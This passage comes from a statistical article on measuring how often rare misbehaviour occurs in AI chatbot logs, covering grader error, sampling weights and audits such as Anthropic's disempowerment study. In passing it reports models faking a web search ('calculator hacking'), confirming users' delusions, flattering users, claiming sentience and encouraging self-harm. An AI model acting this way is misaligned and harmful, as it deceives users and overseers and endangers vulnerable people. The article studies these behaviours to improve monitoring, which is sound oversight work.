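Here m is the number of sampled conversations per user, and ρ measures how alike one user's conversations are, from 0 (no more alike than those of different users) to 1 (identical). Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, uses the same idea to find an effective sample size when one person has written several texts. If every user has ten conversations in the sample, and a user's conversations either all show the behaviour or none do, the design effect is 10, so the 100 cases are equivalent to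 ten independent ones. The Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 81% to 122% of the estimated rate for 100 independent cases, but from 48% to 184% for ten.

Uneven clusters reduce the effective number of cases further. A useful approximation of that number is the square of the total divided by the sum of the squared counts per user. If one user produced 91 of the cases and nine others produced one each, this gives about 1.2 effective cases, because the team has learned a lot about one person and very little about how common such people are.

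Analysts often handle clusters with an adjusted standard error, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes as a "sliding scale" between treating each cluster as one observation and treating every item as independent. This adjustment works badly with only ten affected users. GYROval cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters, and Bowyer and colleagues found that in small samples the adjusted intervals still contained the true value less often than they should. With so few, it is safer to count the affected users and calculate an exact interval from that count.

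A thin uniform sample should rarely contain more than one case from the same user. The team at the invented service samples one conversation in 500, so a user with three affected conversations that week has only about a one in 80,000 chance of having two or more of them in the sample. If ten cases from one user appeared, that user probably had about 5,000 affected conversations that week, which suggests an automated script.

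Clustering matters more when a team checks all or most of its traffic. The service's 550 affected conversations come from 400 users. If 300 of those users had one such conversation, 50 had two and 50 had three, the complete count would be only as informative as about 318 independent cases for predicting future weeks. Its random error would be 5.6% instead of 4.3%, assuming that users and traffic otherwise stayed the same. Williams and colleagues' logs had no account identifiers, so they could not make this correction. It probably matters little for their results, because their samples were likely a tiny share of ChatGPT's traffic.

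### Behaviours that nobody has named yet

Everything so far assumes that the behaviour to look for is already known. Auditors searching for new behaviours have to recognise a pattern before they can count it, and one odd reply among hundreds of thousands may not be enough to reveal one. Before examining GPT-5.4's real traffic, Williams and colleagues therefore set a threshold for how common a new kind of misalignment must be for their audit to find it.

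They assumed that the audit would notice any new type that occurred at least ten times in the sample. They also assumed that there were at most ten new types, and accepted a 5% chance of missing any type above the threshold. Dividing that 5% equally allows a 0.5% chance of error for each type. The threshold is then the lowest rate θ at which:

chance of fewer than 10 cases in 700,000 conversations ≤ 0.05/10 = 0.005

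A type that averaged ten cases would fall short of ten almost half the time, so the average has to be higher, about 20 according to the binomial formula. Dividing 20 by 700,000 gives a threshold of 2.86 in 100,000.

If a perfect grader found no cases of a known behaviour in the same sample, the upper bound on its rate would be 0.43 in 100,000, almost seven times lower than the audit's threshold. Most of the difference comes from requiring ten occurrences. If the audit could recognise a new type from a single example, the threshold would fall to 0.76 in 100,000. The limit of ten types matters much less, since allowing for 100 types would raise the threshold only to about 3.4 in 100,000.

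The audit of GPT-5.4's traffic found no new type of misalignment. If the assumptions hold, this rules out new types above the threshold with 95% confidence. At the invented service, a behaviour just below that threshold could still occur about 286 times a week. If the service's team sampled only 20,000 conversations, the threshold would be one in 1,000, or 10,000 cases a week.

The weakest assumption is that the audit detects every type that occurs ten times. If it had an independent 26% chance of detecting each example, and one detection were enough to find a type, it would find 95% of the types with ten examples. At 5% per example, it would find only 40%. If it had to detect ten examples to find a type, and detected half of them, the threshold would double to 5.7 in 100,000.

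Assuming that an auditor misses each example independently is too optimistic. An auditor that misses one example because the behaviour looks normal will probably miss the other nine for the same reason. A model could subtly flatter users' business plans thousands of times without an auditor treating it as a failure, and a larger sample would not help.

The only evidence for the assumption is one retrospective test, in which the audit found "calculator hacking", where GPT-5.1 used a web browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence, based on one relatively common behaviour. Even if calculator hacking were a typical new type, one success in one attempt would give a 95% lower bound of only 5% on the share of types the audit would find.

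A stronger test would hide ten examples of each of many invented behaviours in the logs, without telling the auditors what the behaviours were. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the auditors would have to find all 59 out of 59 such behaviours to show, with 95% confidence, that they miss fewer than 5% of types. The invented behaviours would also have to be as hard to recognise as the real ones.

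## How labelling errors outnumber real cases

The sample sizes so far were calculated for a grader that never makes mistakes. A real grader might wrongly flag one in 1,000 harmless conversations. For a behaviour that occurs in 10% of conversations, about 99% of its flags would be right. At the invented service, harmless conversations outnumber real cases by about 18,000 to one, so about 95% of the same grader's flags are wrong.

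### Why most flags are false

Precision follows from the base rate and the grader's two error rates:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all conversations that are real cases and are flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share that are harmless but flagged. The hypothetical grader produces 495 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so its precision is 4.7%.

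Raising sensitivity hardly improves precision. A grader that caught all 550 cases, with the same false positive rate, would have a precision of 5.2%. The table gives the precision of a grader with 90% sensitivity at three false positive rates.

| Base rate | False positives: 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% | 47% | 90% |
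| 5.5 in 100,000 (the invented service) | 4.7% | 33% | 83% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in a million | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8% |

As a rule of thumb, about half the flags are real when the false positive rate equals the base rate.

Intrusion detection in computer security has the same problem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small network that produced a million log records a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. If a detector caught every intrusion but also wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless records, only 66% of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 2% would be real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% would make much less difference, reducing the 66% to 58%.

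If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI made this comparison when it published its estimates of users in distress, which included an estimate that one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. Most messages flagged for these signs would be correctly flagged only if the false positive rate were below about one in 10,000, and OpenAI did not publish that rate. The same problem occurs at much higher base rates. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* examined 61 antibody tests and found that, for 49 of the tests, half or more of the positive results could plausibly be false if 1% of people had antibodies.

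OpenAI also noted that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. How many to tolerate depends on the purpose. Suppose a stricter setting cut the invented grader's sensitivity to 50% and its false positive rate to one in 100,000. It would flag 275 real cases and 100 harmless conversations. That setting would be much better for measuring the rate, provided the team knew that the grader misses half the real cases, but missing that many would make it a poor way to find people who need help.

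Pinterest estimates daily how many views go to content that breaks its rules, and it writes its grader's instructions to minimise false positives while keeping recall above a set level. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that the company does this because a false positive rate equal to the true rate of violations nearly doubles the estimate, whereas missing 10% of cases lowers it by 10%.

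### Correcting the flagged rate

If the team knows how often its grader errs, it can work backwards from the flags to the true rate. The flagged rate has two parts:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

true rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

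*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this formula to AI graders. It also adds a confidence interval and a method for deciding how many human labels to use for estimating sensitivity and how many for specificity. At the invented service, the flagged rate is 104.9 in 100,000 and the false positive rate is 100 in 100,000. Dividing the difference, 4.9, by 0.899 gives the true rate of 5.5 in 100,000.

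Because 4.9 is a small difference between two large numbers, a small error in the false positive rate changes the result a lot. If the team thought the false positive rate was 0.09% instead of 0.1%, the corrected rate would be 16.6 in 100,000, three times too high. If it thought the false positive rate was 0.11%, the corrected rate would be −5.6. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the formula gives a negative result, which is meaningless for a rate, whenever the flagged rate is below the false positive rate. An error in sensitivity changes the result far less. Using 80% instead of 90% would give 6.2.

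Even when the team knows both error rates exactly, the estimated rate is subject to chance. A sample of 20,000 conversations would produce about 21 flags, 20 of them false, and the total would typically vary by between four and five. After correction, the estimated rate would have a random error of about 25 in 100,000, and 38% of samples would give a negative estimate. Even if the grader read all 10 million conversations, the random error would be about a fifth of the true rate, because the number of false flags would vary by about 100 from week to week.

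Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studies a different weakness of the formula. The denominator is Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, and the variance of the corrected estimate grows as 1/J². A grader that is little better than chance has a J near zero, and correcting its results can make them less accurate. Fiedler recommends checking J before trusting a corrected estimate. This is sensible for ordinary benchmarks, but a high J doesn't ensure a reliable estimate when the behaviour is rare. The invented grader has a J of 0.90 out of a possible 1, and its corrected estimates are still close to useless.

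A grader that flags nothing causes the opposite problem. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) used generated conversations to study an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The automatic pass/fail check flagged none of 100 conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. With no flags, the correction formula returns zero or less.

A team that finds no flags can still calculate an upper bound on the behaviour's rate, but it must divide the rule-of-three limit by the grader's sensitivity. For 20,000 conversations, the bound rises from 15 in 100,000 with a perfect grader to 75 in 100,000 with one that catches a fifth of cases.

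### What it costs to validate a grader

With a false positive rate of one in 100,000, the invented service's flagged rate would be about 6 in 100,000, close enough to the true rate of 5.5 to use without correction. By the rule of three, the team would have to check about 300,000 harmless conversations and find no false flags to show with 95% confidence that a grader has a false positive rate this low. At a minute each, that is 5,000 hours of reading. One false flag would raise the requirement to about 474,000 conversations.

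The grader would also need a false positive rate well below the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its real rate were half the limit, it would have only a 22% chance of producing no false flags in 300,000 conversations. At a tenth of the limit, the chance would be 74%.

Keeping the current grader and correcting its results would take even more work. To get the corrected rate within 20% of the truth, the team would have to label about 39 million harmless conversations to measure the false positive rate precisely enough. People could measure the behaviour directly, with the same precision, by reading 1.75 million conversations without using the grader.

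Published validation sets are usually far smaller, which can be reasonable for common outcomes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the Rogan–Gladen formula to estimate how many of 65,704 pairs of comments from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. It measured specificity on 94 dissimilar pairs, and the grader got 91 of them right. Even if the grader had got all 94 right, its false positive rate could still have been as high as 3%, nearly 600 times the invented service's base rate.

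That study also assumed that error rates measured on comparisons involving AI reviewers would hold for comparisons between two humans, and called the assumption plausible but untested. This kind of assumption can fail badly. In Fiedler, one grader assessed two models' answers to the same biology questions and had a J of 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Applying one model's error rates to both can reverse which model appears better, which is a problem for any comparison of rates over time. Dobi and colleagues avoid part of the problem by sampling their human-checked items the same way as the items they measure.

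The share of conversations flagged gives an easy upper bound on the grader's false positive rate. *Analysis of the specificity of a COVID-19 antigen test* took results from mass testing in 79 Slovak counties and assumed that every positive was false. Each county's share of positives then gave an upper bound on the test's false positive rate, and the paper used the tightest one. A chatbot developer could do the same with conversations in which the behaviour hardly ever occurs, such as requests for spreadsheet formulas. But the grader may make many more mistakes in conversations about grief or fear, where most of the real cases probably are.

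### What Anthropic's disempowerment study can show

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, covered 1,499,397 conversations held on Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with little bearing on the user's judgement, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. That left 110,233 conversations (7.35%). A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three covered the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and four covered conditions that might make this more likely, such as emotional attachment to the AI.

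Severe potential for reality distortion, which includes confirming a user's delusions or supplying invented information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140. In many of these, the AI emphatically agreed with users who believed they were divine or the target of a conspiracy. In about one conversation in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion were rated positively more often than average.

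The sampling error is small. With about 1,140 cases, the 95% interval for the rate of severe reality distortion is about 0.072% to 0.08%. But that interval assumes every label is correct, and Opus 4.5 may have wrongly rated some conversations as severe. If it did so for 1% of the conversations that passed the screen, those errors would account for about 1,100 severe ratings, nearly the whole total. An error rate of 0.5% would account for about half.

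The validation in the study's appendix can't rule out either possibility. One person labelled 50 conversations on the seven scales, giving 350 labels. Opus 4.5 matched the person's rating exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Even if none of the 50 conversations had contained severe reality distortion and the model had rated them all correctly on that scale, its false positive rate could still have been as high as 6%.

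Agreement within one level is also the wrong measure for this purpose, because it counts a moderate conversation rated severe as a success. The study analysed about 7,200 conversations that the model had rated moderate or severe for reality distortion, about 6,100 of them moderate. If the model had rated one in ten truly moderate conversations as severe, more than half of the severe ratings would be wrong.

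The 50 conversations were not typical of Claude.ai either. They were in English and came from chats that users had chosen to rate, and the researchers deliberately included extra conversations that an earlier classifier had labelled severe. This is a sensible way to test whether a grader recognises severe cases, but it provides little information about how often the grader wrongly flags ordinary conversations, which make up most of the conversations that could be falsely flagged.

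In a separate test of the screening step on 5,000 user-rated conversations, Haiku 4.5 kept about 88% of those that Opus 4.5 rated moderate or severe on any scale. If the same share held for severe reality distortion in ordinary traffic, correcting for missed cases would raise the rate only from 0.076% to about 0.086%. But the test relied on Opus 4.5's labels rather than a person's, so it can't reveal cases that both models missed. The screen also let through 21.6% of the user-rated conversations, compared with 7.35% of ordinary ones, so the two sets clearly differed.

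The researchers adjusted the grader's instructions for detecting signs of actual harm until its answers matched their own judgement on a handful of examples. They argued that a grader prone to false positives would have produced many spurious detections in the larger dataset. This argument limits how high the false positive rate could be, but it doesn't show that the detections were real. The grader found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, so its false positive rate can't be much above 0.048%, but a rate of exactly 0.048% would mean that every detection was wrong.

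Having people read 3,000 screened-in conversations that were not severe would have settled much of this. If Opus 4.5 had wrongly rated none of them severe, at least 90% of its 1,140 severe ratings would very probably be correct. Such a check was difficult because, for privacy, no one at Anthropic read the sampled conversations. The study warns against treating its results as high-precision estimates. The gap between relationships and software is probably real because it is so large, but 0.076% is best read as the rate at which Opus 4.5 gave its highest rating.

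### Rechecking the flags

The most effective remedy is for people to read the flagged conversations. The invented service has about 10,500 of them, and a random 2,000 would contain about 94 real cases, enough to estimate the number of correctly flagged cases to within about 20%. If the team knows the grader's sensitivity, it can divide by that to get the true rate without measuring the false positive rate separately. Reading 2,000 flagged conversations then replaces reading 1.75 million ordinary ones.

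Rechecking can change a count substantially even when the first review was careful. In one batch of Zhang and colleagues' conversations, reviewers flagged 147 suspected problems. A second reviewer, told to try to refute each one, confirmed 85.

The people who recheck the flags also make mistakes. If they wrongly confirmed 1% of the service's false flags, they would add about 100 cases to the 495 real ones, and the estimate would be 20% too high. That is still much more accurate than counting every flag, which gives about 19 times the true rate.

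Missed cases may be harder to prevent. People searching for targets, such as weapons in X-ray images of luggage, tend to miss a larger share of them when they are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. False alarms add to the problem. Axelsson found no experiments on how false alarms affect operators in computer security, but cited research on power stations, mills and ships which suggested that most operators would lose faith in an alarm well before half its warnings were false. A reviewer at the invented service would reject about 20 flags for every one confirmed. Mixing in planted cases would show how many real ones the reviewer was missing.

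Reviewers also miss things that are not rare. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently check 80 conversations for defects. They agreed on 90% of the conversations, but one reported 15 defects and the other nine. In seven of the eight disagreements, one person had missed a real defect. Together they found 15 real defects, and the person who reported fewer caught at most nine of them.

### Finding what the grader missed

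Rechecking flags can't measure the grader's sensitivity, because missed cases have no flag. At the invented service, 55 real cases lie among almost 10 million unflagged conversations, or one in about 182,000. If the team read 20,000 unflagged conversations at random and found nothing, there could still be about 1,500 missed cases in the week, so the 495 confirmed flags would be consistent with any sensitivity from 25% to 100%. Choosing unflagged conversations that resemble known cases, and weighting the results accordingly, makes more sense than reading at random.

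Some defects are missed because of the system around the grading model. The model that judged Zhang and colleagues' ordering agent noted a possible bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of these notes described a problem with the shopping cart or with confirming an order. None of the scoring form's three categories covered such problems, and the model filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". The check that passed or failed each conversation ignored the form's scores and failed none of the 220. Measuring only how well the model recognised defects would have greatly overstated the sensitivity of the whole system.

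Sensitivity also depends on what information the grader is given. The grader needs the record of tool use to detect a false claim that the model ran a search. It may need the model's written reasoning to detect deliberate deception, because an honest mistake and a lie can look the same in the final reply. Suppose the invented service releases a model that writes down less of its reasoning, and the grader's sensitivity falls from 90% to 45%. The number of correctly flagged cases would halve even though the behaviour was as common as before, and the team might wrongly report an improvement. The team could test for this by removing the reasoning from confirmed cases in the old logs and counting how many the grader still flags.

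### Using several graders

Three graders that vote can do far better than one if their mistakes are independent. Suppose each has the same error rates as the invented grader, and a conversation is flagged when at least two of them vote to flag it. Sensitivity rises to 97%, and the false positive rate falls to about three in a million. Over the week, the graders would correctly flag about 535 conversations and wrongly flag about 30, a precision of about 95%.

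The three graders are unlikely to make independent errors, because they may have learned from similar text and they follow the same instructions. A short story written as a suicide note could fool all three. If one in ten of a single grader's false flags came from conversations that fool all three, about 1,000 false flags would remain after the vote, and precision would be only about a third. Adding more graders of the same kind would not remove them.

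Dobi and colleagues report that a panel of three models had better recall and fewer false positives than a typical single model, and closed most of the gap with a single human reviewer. Recall differed between individual models by more than ten percentage points, so a team that changes its grader has to measure recall again. A panel is worth using, but the team should measure its error rates directly rather than calculate them from its members' error rates.

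### Combining human and model labels

Newer statistical methods avoid estimating sensitivity and specificity. In prediction-powered inference (PPI), a model grades a very large set of conversations, and people label a small random sample that the model has also graded. Subtracting the model's average overcount in the small sample from the flagged rate in the large set gives an unbiased estimate, no matter how inaccurate the model is.

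Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large samples, PPI has a smaller random error than the Rogan–Gladen correction. For a rare behaviour, both can be far worse than ignoring the grader. The hypothetical grader makes about 18 false flags for every real case, and both methods have to measure that overcount precisely from the small sample. PPI++, a refinement of PPI, deals with this by giving the grader's labels less weight when they are less informative.

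The table applies the formulas to the invented service. The middle three rows assume an unlimited supply of graded logs, and the last assumes the team already knows the grader's sensitivity.

| Method | Human labels for an estimate within 20% |
|---|---|
| Reading a uniform sample without the grader | 1.75 million |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 39 million |
| PPI | 32 million |
| PPI++ | 1.7 million |
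| Reading a random sample of flagged conversations | 2,000 |

For the invented grader, PPI++ reduces the number of human labels needed by only about 4%. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that the reduction is roughly R², the squared correlation between the grader's labels and the human ones. For a rare behaviour, R² is close to sensitivity multiplied by precision, which here is 0.9 × 0.047, or 0.04. If the grader's false positive rate were one in 100,000, R² would be 0.75, and PPI++ would cut the human labelling by about three-quarters.

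These methods help so little with the invented grader because their standard versions pick conversations for human labelling uniformly at random. So about 999 in every 1,000 labelled conversations are ones the grader did not flag, and almost none of those are real cases.

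## Sampling where the behaviour is likely and weighting back

A team learns much more from the same number of labels if it mostly labels conversations that are likely to show the behaviour. It can still estimate the rate in all traffic, provided that it knows every conversation's chance of selection and none of those chances is zero.

A classifier that takes little compute to run scores every log for how likely it is to show the behaviour. The team groups the logs by score and labels a larger share of the high-scoring groups. It then counts each case it finds as one divided by that log's chance of selection, a number called the sampling weight. A case with a one in ten chance of selection counts as ten, because on average the team misses nine such cases for each one it finds.

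The team uses the classifier's score only to choose which conversations to check. A person or a strong grader then labels each chosen conversation more carefully to decide whether it is a case. A poor classifier therefore makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out in proposing this method for online platforms. The examples below assume that the careful labels are always correct.

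### From weights to a rate

If the team samples at random within each group, it can use the stratified estimator:

estimated total = sum over groups of (conversations in the group × cases found ÷ conversations labelled)

Dividing the total by the number of conversations in all traffic gives the rate. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, published in 1952, is more general, because it allows each conversation i to have its own chance of selection, πᵢ:

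estimated total = sum over the cases found of 1/πᵢ

The two formulas agree when all the conversations in a group have the same chance of being sampled. The estimate is unbiased because each real case adds 1/πᵢ with probability πᵢ and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is one.

Suppose the invented service's 10,000 highest-scoring conversations contain 500 of the week's 550 cases, and the other 9.99 million contain 50. The team labels all 10,000 in the high-scoring group and a random 10,000 of the rest. Each case found in the high-scoring group has a weight of 1, and each case found in the random sample has a weight of 999.

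Without the weights, the team would estimate a rate of 2.5% (about 500 cases among 20,000 labelled conversations), which is about 455 times the true rate. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024), which covers ways to estimate prevalence with a classifier, warns of a related mistake. A labelled sample with extra high-scoring items does not show how scores are distributed in the full data, so an analyst has to correct for the sampling there too.

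The 10,000 labels from the low-scoring group include 0.05 cases on average. In 95% of samples they include none, and the estimated total is 500. In most of the others they include one, which adds 999 to the estimate and brings it to 1,499. The estimates average 550 over many samples, although no single sample can produce that number.

### What the low-scoring conversations may hide

If the team finds no cases in its 10,000 labels from the low-scoring group, the rule of three still allows for up to about 3,000 in the whole group. The team can therefore say only that the week's total is between 500 and about 3,500.

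If a uniform sample of 20,000 found one case, the one-sided 95% bounds would be about 26 and 2,400 cases. Targeting raises the lower bound almost twentyfold, to 500, and this bound does not depend on chance because the team has read all 500 cases. But the upper bound is higher than with uniform sampling, because only half of the labels went to the traffic where unknown cases could be.

The estimate of 500 is within 10% of the truth, but the team can't show this from its data. If the low-scoring group held 500 cases instead of 50, a sample of 10,000 would still contain none 61% of the time, and the team would then report the same result for a week with 1,000 cases.

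More labels from the low-scoring group fix this. The table assumes that the team also labels the whole high-scoring group.

| Labels from the low-scoring group | Average number of cases found there | Most likely number | Upper bound on the week's total, given that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0 | 3,500 |
| 100,000 | 0.5 | 0 | 800 |
| 500,000 | 2.5 | 2 | 625 |
| 1 million | 5 | 5 | 600 |

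The advantage of targeted over uniform sampling is much clearer with a larger budget. With 110,000 labels in all, the targeted design typically gives a range of 500 to 800 for the total. A uniform sample of the same size would typically find six cases and give a range of about 240 to 1,080.

A team can also decide how many missed cases it will tolerate and calculate how many labels it needs from the low-scoring group. It needs three times the group's size divided by the tolerated number of missed cases, provided the labelling finds no cases. In a group of about 10 million, ruling out more than 300 missed cases takes about 100,000 labels.

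The same calculation applies to any study that screens conversations before grading them. The screen in *Who's in Charge?* removed about 1.39 million conversations. If the researchers graded a random 10,000 of these and found no severe reality distortion, they could put an upper bound of about 420 on the number of missed cases, compared with the 1,140 they counted.

Large weights also magnify labelling mistakes. One false positive among the 10,000 low-scoring conversations would add 999 cases to the estimate, so people should check every case the grader flags there.

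### Dividing the labels among the groups

In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman published a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels among groups to minimise random error. As *TS-Neyman* (2026) states it, each group's share should be proportional to N × S, where N is the group's size and S is the standard deviation of the labels within it. For yes-or-no labels, S is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the rate in the group. If p is small, N × S is close to the square root of the product of the group's size and its number of cases.

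At the invented service, the low-scoring group has a tenth as many cases as the high-scoring one but 999 times as many conversations. Neyman's rule therefore gives it about ten times as many labels, or 18,200 of the 20,000. The sample still concentrates on likely cases, because it includes 18% of the high-scoring conversations and only 0.2% of the others.

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* suggests that groups with very low rates need few labels, because a small sample is enough to estimate their rates well. This works well for common violations, but when a behaviour is rare, a tiny error in the estimated rate for a group of 9.99 million can amount to more cases than all the other groups contain.

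Adding an intermediate group reduces the random error further. Suppose the 90,000 highest-scoring conversations in the low-scoring group hold 40 of its 50 cases, and the team makes them a separate group. The table compares four ways to use 20,000 labels.

| Design | Labels per group, from highest to lowest scores | Random error of the estimated total | Upper bound on cases in the lowest group if the sample finds none there |
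|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sample | No groups | 524 | – |
| Whole high-scoring group, plus 10,000 others | 10,000 and 10,000 | 223 | 3,000 |
| Neyman's rule, two groups | 1,800 and 18,200 | 172 | 1,640 |
| Neyman's rule, three groups | 3,100, 2,700 and 14,200 | 96 | 2,090 |

With the intermediate group, each of the 40 cases has a weight of about 33 instead of about 550, so catching or missing one changes the estimate much less. But the upper bound is higher because fewer labels go to the lowest group, and the bound depends only on that group's size and the number of labels from it. Even if a better classifier moves almost every case out of the lowest group, the team will need just as many labels to show that few remain.

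If the team wants to study the failures or help the affected users, it should label all 500 high-scoring cases and accept a larger random error. Neyman's rule with two groups would minimise that error, but the team would leave about 410 of those cases unread.

Neyman's rule also requires the rate in each group, which the team doesn't know. Teams usually estimate it from a small pilot sample, but this can fail badly when cases are rare. A pilot of 1,000 low-scoring conversations would find no cases 99.5% of the time. The estimated S for that group would then be zero, and the rule would give the group no more labels. The team would report 500 cases, with no sign that it had missed any.

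*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a proof that a small pilot can make the rule less efficient than dividing the labels equally. It also notes that *TS-Neyman* reported severe failures when pilots were sparse. That paper's method updates the division as labels come in and draws each group's variability at random from the values the data still allow, so a group with no cases so far can keep receiving labels. For very rare behaviour, it is simpler to set a minimum number of labels for the lowest group in advance, based on how many missed cases the team can tolerate.

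### Pinterest's daily measurements

Pinterest has based its daily estimates of views of rule-breaking posts on a weighted design for over a year. Dobi and colleagues do not divide the posts into groups. They give each post its own chance of selection, proportional to:

views × (risk score + a small constant)

The risk score comes from the models Pinterest already uses to enforce its rules. The small constant keeps every post's chance of selection above zero, even if its score is near zero. If a post has no score yet, the system fills in a typical one, such as the day's median, so that new posts are not left out. The estimator then divides each labelled post's contribution by its chance of selection.

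For the same number of labels, sampling with the risk score found 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violations in three policy areas as sampling by views alone. Pinterest keeps the rates confidential, so outsiders can't tell how rare the violations were.

Precision improves by a smaller factor than the number of violations found. Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 posts, 0.5% of which broke the rules, and drew samples of 10,000. Adding the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%. Narrowing the interval that much without the score would take about 3.4 times as many labels. The simulated violations were about 90 times as common as the invented service's behaviour.

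Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. When Dobi and colleagues squared the score, the interval narrowed by a further 15% or so. But when they raised it to the fourth power, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, even though a fifth of the sampled posts were violations. A few posts with a tiny chance of selection had very large weights, and the effective sample size fell to about 1% of the number of labels. Dobi and colleagues recommend using the lowest power that finds enough violations.

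The system also works with a classifier that becomes less accurate over time. In simulations, the intervals became 27% wider with moderately degraded scores and 63% wider with severely degraded ones, but the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average. Otherwise, an update to the classifier could be mistaken for a trend in users' behaviour. Whenever Pinterest updates the score, it calculates the rate with both the old and new versions and checks that the results agree.

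With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy area, Pinterest can typically detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in the rate from one week to the next. Dobi and colleagues treat their formula for the detectable change as a best case because it assumes that each day's error is independent. They found that in many areas, labelling quality and shifts in topic caused more of the day-to-day variation than sampling did.

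Labelling a new sample for every product experiment would be slow and expensive. Pinterest instead works out once how often posts with each score break the rules, then estimates the rate in each experiment from the scores alone (Xu, Paek and colleagues, 2026, *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing*). This would be risky for a very rare behaviour. At the invented service, overstating the rate among low-scoring conversations by one in 100,000 would add about 100 cases to a total of 550.

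Even the largest platforms can't measure every rate. Meta's *prevalence metric* gives only an upper limit for violations that people see very infrequently.

### Complaints, keyword hits and volunteered logs

Keyword searches, complaints, thumbs-down ratings and logs volunteered by harmed users can produce many real cases, but they can't show how often a behaviour occurs. Nobody knows a conversation's chance of ending up in such a collection, and for many conversations that chance is close to zero. A keyword search may miss someone who uses an unusual euphemism for suicide, and someone who is delighted that a chatbot confirmed a delusion has no reason to complain.

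Selecting conversations by thumbs-down ratings can even over-represent the wrong cases. In *Who’s in Charge?*, conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief received a higher share of positive ratings than average. Conversations in which users had acted on the AI's advice against their own values received a much lower share, probably because many of these users expressed regret. A team that read only thumbs-down conversations would find many users who regretted what they had done and relatively few who still held a false belief. Dobi and colleagues similarly found only a weak correlation between Pinterest's measured rates and confirmed user reports.

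The team can use such collections for measurement if it also samples the conversations outside them. For example, it can label every keyword hit and a random sample of the conversations without a hit. It can do the same with complaints if it can link them to the logs. The keyword list or complaint form then serves as the lightweight classifier, and the upper bound again depends on how many of the other conversations the team labels.

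If the targeted cases' chances of selection can't be worked out, those cases should be left out of the rate. *RealCompanion* (2026), a test of how well models understand people from their past conversations, takes this approach. Its sample of ordinary user messages has 1,169 that can be scored, but only 40 require the model to remember something, so it adds 364 messages chosen because they require memory. It uses the added messages to compare models on memory, but calculates every rate for ordinary traffic from the ordinary sample alone.

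In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They found participants through an open survey, referrals from journalists and the Human Line Project, which supports people emotionally harmed by AI. They left out logs with no evidence of delusions. They then used a language model to check 391,562 messages for 28 features, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient.

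Such claims appeared in 21.2% of the chatbots' messages, and 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages. Romantic interest from either side also predicted that the conversation would continue for more than twice as long. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10% of cases. When users expressed violent thoughts, it encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases, although one passage of the paper gives the figure as 17%.

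These figures describe the course of a delusional spiral in people who had one and were willing to share it. They don't show how many users have one, and Moore and colleagues say their sample is not representative. The data are detailed but cover only 19 participants, who contributed about 20,600 messages each on average.

Comparing these figures with rates from ordinary traffic can give absurd results. Moore and colleagues confirmed 69 messages with suicidal thoughts, or about 18 in 100,000, in the chats of people whom chatbots had seriously harmed. OpenAI estimates 50 in 100,000 for all ChatGPT traffic. The harmed users' rate is lower even if we double it to allow for the chatbots' own messages, probably because OpenAI also counted implicit signs, while Moore and colleagues counted explicit statements and set a strict threshold to avoid false positives.

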